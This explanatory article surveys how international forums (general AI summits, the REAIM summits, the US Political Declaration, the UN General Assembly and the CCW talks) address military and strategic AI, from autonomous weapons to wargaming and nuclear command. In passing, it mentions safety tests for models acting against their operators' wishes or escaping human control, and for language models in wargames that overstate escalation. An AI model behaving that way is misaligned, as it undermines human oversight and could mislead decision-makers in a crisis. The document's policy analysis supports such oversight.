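# International AI summits and the governance of military and strategic AI

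## What is military and strategic AI, and which forums discuss it?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, from scheduling truck repairs to choosing targets. United Nations documents call this "AI in the military domain". Governments have discussed one part of it, weapons that attack without a human decision, since 2014. Since 2023 they have also discussed other military uses, at general AI summits, at summits devoted to military AI and at the United Nations. Nearly everything they have agreed is non-binding, meaning that states offer political support but take on no legal duty. How effective these agreements can be depends partly on which use of AI they address.

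Neither "AI" nor "military" has a fixed meaning in the UN's phrase. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) treat AI as a catch-all for techniques that let computers solve problems that once required human thought. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) find no universal definition of "military". They note that some armed forces assist the police, guard borders and deliver medical supplies, while others only handle defence and combat. A camera system that recognises faces at a border crossing could therefore be military AI in one country and police equipment in another. Diplomats have mostly argued about what the software does, though,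 and on that basis there are four uses to distinguish.

### Four uses of AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a probable case, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Human operators directed the drone towards the station, and according to an investigation by *The New York Times*, software then chose the specific target, apparently some propane tanks. The drone would not have counted as autonomous if a pilot had chosen the tanks over a video link, or if the software had suggested them to an operator who decided to fire. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and that people who operate autonomous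 weapons may not know exactly what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

The wording of the definition decides which weapons a future agreement would cover. The main negotiating body is the group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of arms. Bruun and colleagues describe two disputes in the group in 2025. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a system identify targets as well as select and engage them, so that it would exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word might narrow the talks too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality is an effect of how people use a weapon.

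On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a working characterization that mentions all three functions and loss of life, but depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The chair explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the system's intended purpose is irrelevant. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks this characterization is broad. In a network where one sensor spots a target, a second machine analyses the data and a third fires, equipment that is not a weapon might count as part of one.

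Decision-support systems gather, rank or recommend information or options for a person who makes the decision. In military operations they help commanders plan missions, analyse targets and compare courses of action, usually faster than human staff could. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that they might improve compliance with the law, for example by combining a bomb's blast radius with population density and the time of day to estimate the danger to civilians. The best-known example is Israel's reported use of such software to inform targeting decisions in Gaza. SIPRI observed that the characterization in an earlier CCW draft would not cover such systems. The September wording also seems to exclude them when a person has to approve each attack. It is less clear whether it excludes an analytical tool that can send its output either to an officer or straight to a weapon, because under that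 wording only the capability of the tool and weapon combined matters.

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which the players' decisions shape events. Armed forces use wargames for training, analysis and planning, and Persi Paoli and colleagues describe how AI can supply a realistic adversary by drawing on intelligence and lessons from past operations. A defence ministry might, for example, use a wargame to study how a neighbouring state would respond to a naval blockade. Officers would play their own government, a language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) would play the neighbour's cabinet, and analysts would write up the result for the minister. Other kinds of strategic analysis work in much the same way, such as when software reads diplomatic and military reporting and estimates whether a rival is preparing to attack.

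Nuclear command, control and communications are the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders and releases its own weapons. AI could be used at many points in this system. For example, a program could examine signals from early-warning satellites and alert a duty officer if a flash of heat looks like a missile launch. This example is hypothetical, as most public discussion has to be. Persi Paoli and colleagues caution that the secrecy and complexity of these systems make any detailed account partly speculative. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making, but such declarations don't necessarily exclude AI from the sensors and analysis that those decisions depend on.

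### What makes a use strategic

AI is strategic when it informs decisions about whether to fight, how to deter an opponent from attacking, or how far to escalate a conflict in intensity or scope. The software produces a forecast, a ranking or advice, which affects events only when a person acts on it. The blockade wargame is strategic in this sense even though nobody fires a shot. The drone in Zaporizhzhia is not, although a similar drone could have strategic consequences if it hit a foreign embassy by mistake. The same language model could help a captain choose a road or help a head of government decide on mobilisation, but only the second use is strategic.

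This human step makes strategic AI safer than an autonomous weapon in one respect, because a person can still reject the AI's recommendation. But people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. Persi Paoli and colleagues list miscalculation and unintended escalation among the main security risks of military AI, particularly where it speeds up decisions.

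The human step also makes strategic uses harder to regulate. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, is largely about attacks. As A News summarises it, the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. An attack happens at a particular time and place, and investigators can examine the wreckage afterwards, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. A minister who concludes from a wargame that the other side will back down leaves no such evidence. The central demand in the debate on autonomous weapons is that a human being should decide, and the minister already meets it, at least formally. Outsiders can rarely check whether the minister weighed the machine's advice or simply followed it.

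### Declarations, resolutions, treaties and norms

International texts on these subjects differ in who adopts them, how they are adopted, and how much force they have. Summit declarations have the least. The host government typically circulates a draft, and each of the other governments decides whether to endorse it. There is usually no vote, so a state that declines cannot block the declaration and is not committed to it. States that endorse it take on no legal duty, though they risk embarrassment if they ignore it.

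The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopts resolutions by majority. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee, which covers disarmament and international security. In December 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel, Russia and the United States were among those voting against. Such resolutions do not oblige states to change what their armed forces do, but the Assembly can use them to request a report from the secretary-general or convene a meeting.

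A treaty is legally binding on the states that join it. The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but they decide by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that any one of the 128 parties can therefore block an agreement, and that any agreement they do reach is likely to be limited to the little they all accept. Under that rule, Russia's or the United States' objection alone would have stopped the resolution of December 2025.

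States chose this forum partly because of its consensus rule, which critics say makes obstruction easy. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, the rule was clearly important to governments when they considered where to discuss autonomous weapons. A country developing such weapons has little reason to stay in a forum where others can outvote it, and a treaty without the main military powers would not cover most of the relevant arsenals. States can also reach a treaty without consensus. Bruun and colleagues point to the conventions on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which states concluded outside the UN, and note that the General Assembly is another possible venue.

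A text adopted by consensus is not necessarily legally binding. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described the CCW talks as an attempt to agree by consensus on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations later. When the expert group was about to finish that text, Türkiye's delegate put on record that it created no new legal obligations. The mandate that followed in November 2026 also leaves the question of legal force open. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

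A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for a group of states, whether or not it is law. It exists to the extent that governments follow it, expect others to follow it, and feel the need to explain themselves when they do not. No forum can adopt a norm by a vote, but declarations and resolutions may put one into words or encourage one to form. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose a UN process to agree first on core principles for military AI and later develop them into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct or a political declaration.

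States often disagree about whether a given standard is already law. By 2025 most participants in the CCW talks had endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", meaning that people using an autonomous weapon must exercise as much control as the circumstances require. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, argued that existing humanitarian law implicitly requires this. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States considered it useful guidance on complying with the law but not a legal requirement in itself. Both sides could accept the phrase as a norm, which may be why it attracted so much support.

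### The forums

Five forums matter most, and their remits only partly overlap. The general AI summits deal mainly with civilian technology. The UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance also have mandates for non-military uses only. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began, a US-led Political Declaration and the General Assembly cover military AI as a whole. The CCW is the only forum in the table that already has a treaty to build on, but its mandate extends only to lethal autonomous weapons. Strategic uses of AI, such as wargaming and advising leaders, therefore fall to the broader military forums, which have so far worked through non-binding texts.

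| Forum | Start | Membership | How it decides | Uses it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI summits | November 2023, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Each government chooses whether to endorse a declaration | Mainly civilian AI; a separate declaration in Paris in 2025 concerned human control of AI-enabled weapons |
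| REAIM summits | February 2023, in The Hague | Participating states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Each state chooses whether to endorse the outcome text | All military uses |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy | February 2023; amended that November | More than 50 endorsing states by May 2025, according to Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* | Each state chooses whether to endorse | All military uses of AI and autonomy |
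| UN General Assembly and First Committee | First resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, on AI in the military domain in 2024 | All UN member states | Majority vote | Autonomous weapons in one series of resolutions, other military uses in a second |
| CCW | Treaty adopted in 1980; expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 | 128 states parties | Consensus | Lethal autonomous weapons |

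## Why have the general AI summits said so little about war?

Governments have met at four general AI summits since 2023, and none of the four main declarations includes a commitment on military AI. The only such commitment is in a separate declaration on weapons that a minority of the governments signed in Paris in February 2025. The main declarations don't explain the omission, so the reasons have to be inferred from governments' behavior and their statements elsewhere.

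### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss "frontier" AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term mainly for general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration, including China, Israel, Ukraine and the United States, but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later.

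The Bletchley Declaration lists areas of daily life where AI is already used, such as housing, transport, health and justice. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from systems that depart from human intentions, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. All three could matter in a war, but the declaration never uses the words "military" or "weapon", and it mentions "peace" only once, among the things AI might improve.

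The United States addressed military AI outside the summit. During the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 31 states had signed the US-led Political Declaration on military AI. The Center for a New American Security's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* reports that the signatories included Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not China or Russia. China did join the summit's general text that week.

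South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and that 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024) lists the ten as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

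Almost all of these are American allies, and eight of them belonged to the G7 or co-hosted the event. If China's presence had been the only obstacle at Bletchley, this group could have said something about armed forces. Its leaders instead set out three goals: safety, innovation and inclusivity. In the version of their statement that Canada's Prime Minister published, they call for cooperation to protect democratic values and human rights, narrow digital divides and advance the UN's development goals.

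### Paris and the declaration on weapons

France held the third summit, with India, on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit to shift attention from the dangers of advanced models to the benefits of AI. Bruun and colleagues report that 62 states, the African Union and the EU signed the main statement. The statement's six priorities are access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. China signed, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not, and Russia was not invited. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson who complained that the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

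On 11 February France also published the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. Its central commitment, according to France's submission to the UN secretary-general, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, is that signatories will not authorise an autonomous weapon system to make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

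The only summit text about weapons had much narrower support than the main statement. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, counts 26 signatories, most of them European; France later counted 28 supporting countries. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* names Bulgaria, Chile, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal among the supporters, and reports that neither the United Kingdom nor the United States signed. Britain's complaint about national security therefore did not lead it to support the weapons text.

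The commitment is also weaker than it may sound. Members of the left-wing party La France insoumise quoted a passage from it in an amendment before the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house. The passage covers only weapons that operate "completely" outside human control, although the members described the commitment as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons. A signatory could argue that a weapon like the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which operators reportedly steered towards the gas station, was still partly under human control and so allowed.

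The central commitment also does not cover software that only advises. Yet France told the UN that its armed forces are working to integrate AI into planning, and that commanders must be able to question an AI system's output and disregard it. That is a sensible standard for decision-support systems, but France offered it as a national position.

Unlike the earlier summits, the Paris summit did address military AI. The French defence ministry organised "Military Talks" at the École Militaire on 10 February for military practitioners, industry and civil society. Sofia Romansky, an HCSS analyst who spoke there, saw this as a break with the status quo, though she noted that neither Paris document established concrete and immediate governance measures.

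### New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

The New Delhi Declaration, from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, does not mention armed forces or weapons. The full text, reprinted in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), covers skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources and economic growth. A passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises voluntary measures by industry and technical solutions. The declaration is non-binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including China and the United States, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

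Israel and Russia also endorsed the declaration. Two months earlier, they and the United States had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI. All three were evidently willing to endorse an international text on AI when it did not concern their armed forces.

The Swiss government says the next summit will take place in Geneva in the first half of 2027. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Swiss President Guy Parmelin said the Geneva summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. International law includes the law of armed conflict, so Switzerland could put military AI on the agenda without changing the theme. However, the government has assigned the preparations to its department for environment, transport, energy and communications, with support from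 the foreign ministry, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Between summits, in September 2026, 22 countries also called for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, one of the main organisers, named lethal uses of autonomous systems among his three main worries. But the proposals are about common standards, incident reports and tests before companies deploy their models. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign.

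### The same division at the UN and in Europe

In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms of its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote, and limited both to non-military uses. The panel's 40 members assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Governments and others use the Dialogue to discuss topics such as open-source models, transparency and human oversight.

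Leaving out military uses did not win US support. Bruun and colleagues note that the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch. In February 2026 it voted against the panel, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace objected that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

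Russia had a similar experience in November 2026 in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. It had worked with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea to draft an AI resolution that expressly excluded military use. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. A Russian diplomat called the text "depoliticised", but Western states opposed it, particularly its provisions on sharing technology.

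Binding European texts also separate military from civilian AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention of the same year excludes national defence. The EU is less strict about this separation when it promotes AI. In October 2025 the European Commission made defence one of 11 flagship sectors for adopting AI, which Bruun and colleagues describe as a departure from its usual separation of military and civilian AI.

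### Why governments leave war out

Sovereignty is the most explicit reason. The preamble to the AI Act states that national security is the sole responsibility of member states, and that public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. In New Delhi, participants promised to seek a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". A fear of falling behind underlies this principle. In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, describes a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments see the need for restrictions but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries press ahead.

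The choice of ministry also matters, because officials in science, technology or communications ministries have little authority over armed forces. Britain's science and technology department published the background paper for Bletchley, India's information technology minister spoke for the New Delhi summit, and Switzerland has put its communications department in charge. This may explain why leaders in Seoul kept to civilian subjects even though the group was small and friendly. It is also consistent with what happened in Paris, where the defence ministry ran its own event.

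The third reason is that hosts want wide support, which is harder to get for a text on military AI. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 states at the REAIM summit in Spain signed its principles on military AI. China and the United States declined, but both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration the same month. A host who wants both countries to endorse a summit's declaration therefore has good reason to avoid the subject.

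However, military AI does not necessarily put off most governments, especially when a text only commits them to more talks. The General Assembly's resolution on military AI won 167 votes, far more than either the scientific panel or Russia's resolution. But including the subject tends to lose the support of the states with the most advanced armed forces.

### Can the two be kept apart?

One objection to leaving war out is that armed forces use the same general-purpose models that these summits discuss. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, general-purpose technologies whose effects spread across economies and societies, and expects it to influence war as well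 as diplomacy. France warned the UN that AI's dual civilian and military use could intensify an arms race, and that non-state groups might build new weapons from off-the-shelf civilian technology.

Civilian safety work carries over to military AI to some extent. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. A model that is easier to control is presumably safer in military as well as civilian use.

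But these tests mostly cover what a malicious user could do with a model, or what the model might do against its operators' wishes. When a government uses a model in a wargame, the user is legitimate and the model does as it is told, but it might still exaggerate a neighbour's willingness to fight. A developer could show that its model refuses to help a terrorist make a pathogen and still learn nothing about this risk.

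There is still a good argument for separate forums. Civilian safety proposals depend on openness, which armed forces will often refuse. For example, the appeal President Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2026 would put non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The REAIM principles, by contrast, encourage states to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". If a general summit covered military AI, that qualification might spread to its civilian commitments, and companies with defence contracts could use it to withhold test results.

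This argument justifies leaving the conduct of armed forces to other forums, but not ignoring how the models behave in a crisis. Governments at a general summit could ask developers to test whether their models recommend escalation too readily, as they already encourage tests for other dangerous capabilities. Developers could run these tests before selling a model to a defence ministry, and no army would have to reveal how it uses the results.

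## What have the summits on military AI agreed?

Governments have produced a text at each of the three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The texts have become more specific, and the latest has the least support. China and the United States both endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 but China did not, and neither endorsed the text from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

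### The Hague and the Call to Action

The Netherlands began the REAIM summits to widen a debate that had mostly been about autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, it also wanted to include companies and researchers and give the work on norms new momentum. South Korea co-hosted the first summit, which brought about 2,000 people from more than 80 countries to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign minister contrasted the effort with traditional arms control, saying that governing AI was much more about managing risk (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*). Arms-control treaties usually limit which weapons a state may own. The three REAIM texts prohibit nothing. They are based on the premise that armed forces will adopt AI, and are meant to make mistakes and abuse less likely.

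The REAIM (2023) Call to Action has 25 points, and the first 16 are mostly shared observations. Endorsers recognise, for instance, that they cannot fully foresee how AI will affect military operations. They also accept that a state may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI before testing it enough. A government could cite that point to support moving faster or more slowly, which probably made the text easier to sign.

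Endorsers' main commitment is to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI. Human oversight should account for the limited time and capacity people may have, and personnel should understand a system's limitations, such as biases in its data. States should also write national strategies, exchange good practice and build expertise together. The call is open to companies and universities as well as governments, and encourages companies to share their policies on responsible use as far as commercial secrecy and national security permit.

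Hoekstra counted more than 60 endorsing countries at the close of the summit. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, puts the number at more than 50. Courthouse News reported that China, the Netherlands and the United States had signed and that twenty other participating countries had not. Ynetnews reported that Israel declined to sign.

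### The American declaration

The United States presented its own text in The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the revised version with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration.

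Its ten measures give more practical instructions than the Call to Action does. Armed forces should give each AI system explicit, well-defined uses, test it for those uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", whether or not these are weapons. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to judge its output in context and resist automation bias. Other measures cover legal reviews, appropriate care by personnel, unintended bias and documentation that auditors can follow.

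According to the commentary, the auditors are the state's own defence personnel, and outsiders gain no right to inspect anything. The measure on bias covers only unintended bias because, as Steene and Jenks explain, a defence ministry might deliberately build a preference into software that screens personnel for promotion, for example to favour people with language skills.

The American text was firmer than the Call to Action in that its endorsers state that they "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so, whereas the Call to Action mostly invites and encourages. Support still grew quickly, from about 30 states when Kamala Harris made her announcement in early November 2023 to 47 later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). The South China Morning Post listed Japan, Singapore and South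 Korea among the endorsers.

In March 2024 the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the declaration had 54 endorsers by then, and that they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The US administration then changed, and Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* records that the process stopped in 2025. The endorsers lost the regular meetings meant for comparing their progress, and the REAIM summits became the main place outside the UN to compare it.

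### Seoul and the Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. Lee reported in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that 96 nations sent government representatives. The summit produced a 20-point Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

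The Blueprint is more specific than the Call to Action about what could go wrong. Its text, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), mentions arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. It also calls for particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations, whereas the Call to Action only noted that AI can influence decisions. The Blueprint adds that people can never transfer responsibility to machines. It also includes a sentence on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the Call to Action, issued in The Hague, does not.

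The Blueprint's practical commitments are weaker than its analysis. States that joined it committed to further discussion of measures such as testing protocols, national oversight and continuous monitoring, but did not promise to test their systems to any standard. The Blueprint also stresses that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research and development and does not hamper it. Just Security found that the text gave little detail on how to carry out its actions. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) described it as a step forward, but said it would achieve nothing unless countries committed resources to it.

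China sent representatives to the Seoul summit but did not endorse the resulting blueprint (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). According to Just Security, China objected mainly to the sentence on nuclear weapons.

### The commission and *Responsible by Design*

At the summit in The Hague, the Dutch foreign ministry had also launched an independent body, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, to work out what the summits' principles would mean in practice. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies ran its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and the 17 other commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Between July 2024 and the summer of 2025, the commission met in North America, East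 Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe.

The commissioners alone are responsible for the resulting report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), though its acknowledgements thank the defence ministries of Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom for their comments. South Korea launched the report at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the month in which the third summit was originally due. Bruun and colleagues observe that the launch kept the REAIM process active after the organisers postponed the summit to February 2026.

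The title sums up the report's main idea, which is that armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage of development, and into the institutions that will use it. For example, if an army commissioned software that ranks possible targets, the contract would specify what the operator must be able to see and question.

RSIS lists the commission's five core recommendations:

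- Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
- Conclude a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control.
- Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
- Develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

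States with functioning defence ministries could adopt the first two on their own, at least on paper. The other three need new agreements or institutions, and the governments that met in A Coruña took up none of the three.

The report also lists many AI systems that armed forces already use. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, picks out NATO's decision-support tool FELIX, the Maven system that NATO buys from the American company Palantir, the Chinese language model ChatBIT and Israel's Harpy weapon. She concludes that diplomacy has fallen far behind military practice.

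### A Coruña and Pathways to Action

About 1,200 people attended the third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome text, Pathways to Action, has 28 paragraphs, 21 of which are recommendations. In the introduction, participants say it is time to put the principles of the two earlier texts into practice.

Much of what REAIM published this time resembles the content of a regulation. It says armed forces should test and validate systems, and link each one to the uses they have tested it for. They should keep audit trails, report incidents and record the lessons. Operators and the officers above them should complete structured training before they use a system in operations. Each government should consider naming a senior official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, to coordinate the work. The text also recommends voluntary confidence-building measures between states, including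 joint table-top exercises, visits to research centres and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

Most of these recommendations give governments wide discretion. Governments should "consider" risk assessments and crisis communication, certify systems "where appropriate", and share information about their oversight where consistent with national security. Even so, the recommendations are easier to check than anything from The Hague or Seoul. For example, a member of parliament could ask a defence minister for a yes-or-no answer on whether the ministry has named a responsible officer.

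The emphasis on records and chains of command reflects a change in how some defence officials think about human control. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, told the summit that the rule that a human must trigger each weapon is out of date, even for conventional weapons. In his view, regulations should define who is responsible along the whole chain of command and throughout a system's life. The text accordingly lets the degree of human involvement depend on context, though it includes a sentence that decision-support systems should not replace human judgement.

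Five commissioners presented their report at the summit, according to HCSS, and Pathways to Action takes note of it. RSIS finds that the text adopts the report's recommendations on law and national policy but omits those on nuclear weapons, permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS attributes the nuclear omission to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals, and the other two to the cost of sustaining new bodies. The network of experts is only partly omitted, because the text recommends regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which could do some of the network's work without a central office.

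### Why support fell

| Summit | Text | Countries attending | Countries endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action, 25 points | More than 80 | More than 60, by the host's count | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, 20 points | 96 | 61 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action, 28 paragraphs | 85 | 35 on the day; 45 on the host's later list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

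Nearly two-thirds of the states in Seoul supported the Blueprint, while 41 per cent of those in A Coruña signed that summit's declaration on the day. Some governments signed later. RSIS counted 40 endorsements after three weeks, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. That is still well below Seoul's total. Roughly two-thirds of the 45 states are European, four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama).

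Several delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that tension and uncertainty in relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute, in the weeks before the summit, over a possible American annexation of Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, add that governments unsure of their standing with Washington or Beijing find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose. Horowitz was a REAIM commissioner and so helped to shape the process he is writing about.

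The wording of the text also played a part. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Their reluctance is understandable. A government can agree that humans remain responsible for their decisions without changing anything, because its own law already holds people responsible. But if it agrees to keep audit trails and report incidents, it may have to change contracts and procedures, and critics can point out when it has not.

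It is hard to tell which of the two explanations matters more. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the five European Union members missing from Spain's list. All five had co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on military AI two months earlier, even though the United States voted against it, so they did not object to the subject and American disapproval had not deterred them then. Relations with Washington had since worsened, but the commitments had also become more demanding, as the resolution mainly arranged three days of talks, and either change could explain why the five are missing.

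A third explanation is that states can now also discuss military AI in the General Assembly. RSIS considers this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which lead the REAIM process, also sponsored the UN resolutions to bring the summits' ideas to more countries. A government with few diplomats might still prefer to concentrate on one forum, but that would better explain low turnout than why states that went to Spain declined to sign.

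### The great powers

The United States helped drive the first two summits. Its position changed with the administration, and Just Security finds the reasons in government documents. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepts any lawful use of AI. The new National Defense Strategy dismisses the rules-based international order as an abstraction. When the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI in October 2025, it warned of a global regime that would put American forces under centralised control.

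None of that is a specific objection to Pathways to Action, most of which resembles the declaration that the United States wrote in 2023. Both include testing for defined uses, legal reviews, training and documentation. Washington seems to object more to international norm-building itself than to these practices. It also has not abandoned the summits altogether. It sent a delegation to A Coruña, though a much smaller one than to Seoul, and Just Security notes that it has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a role for the UN.

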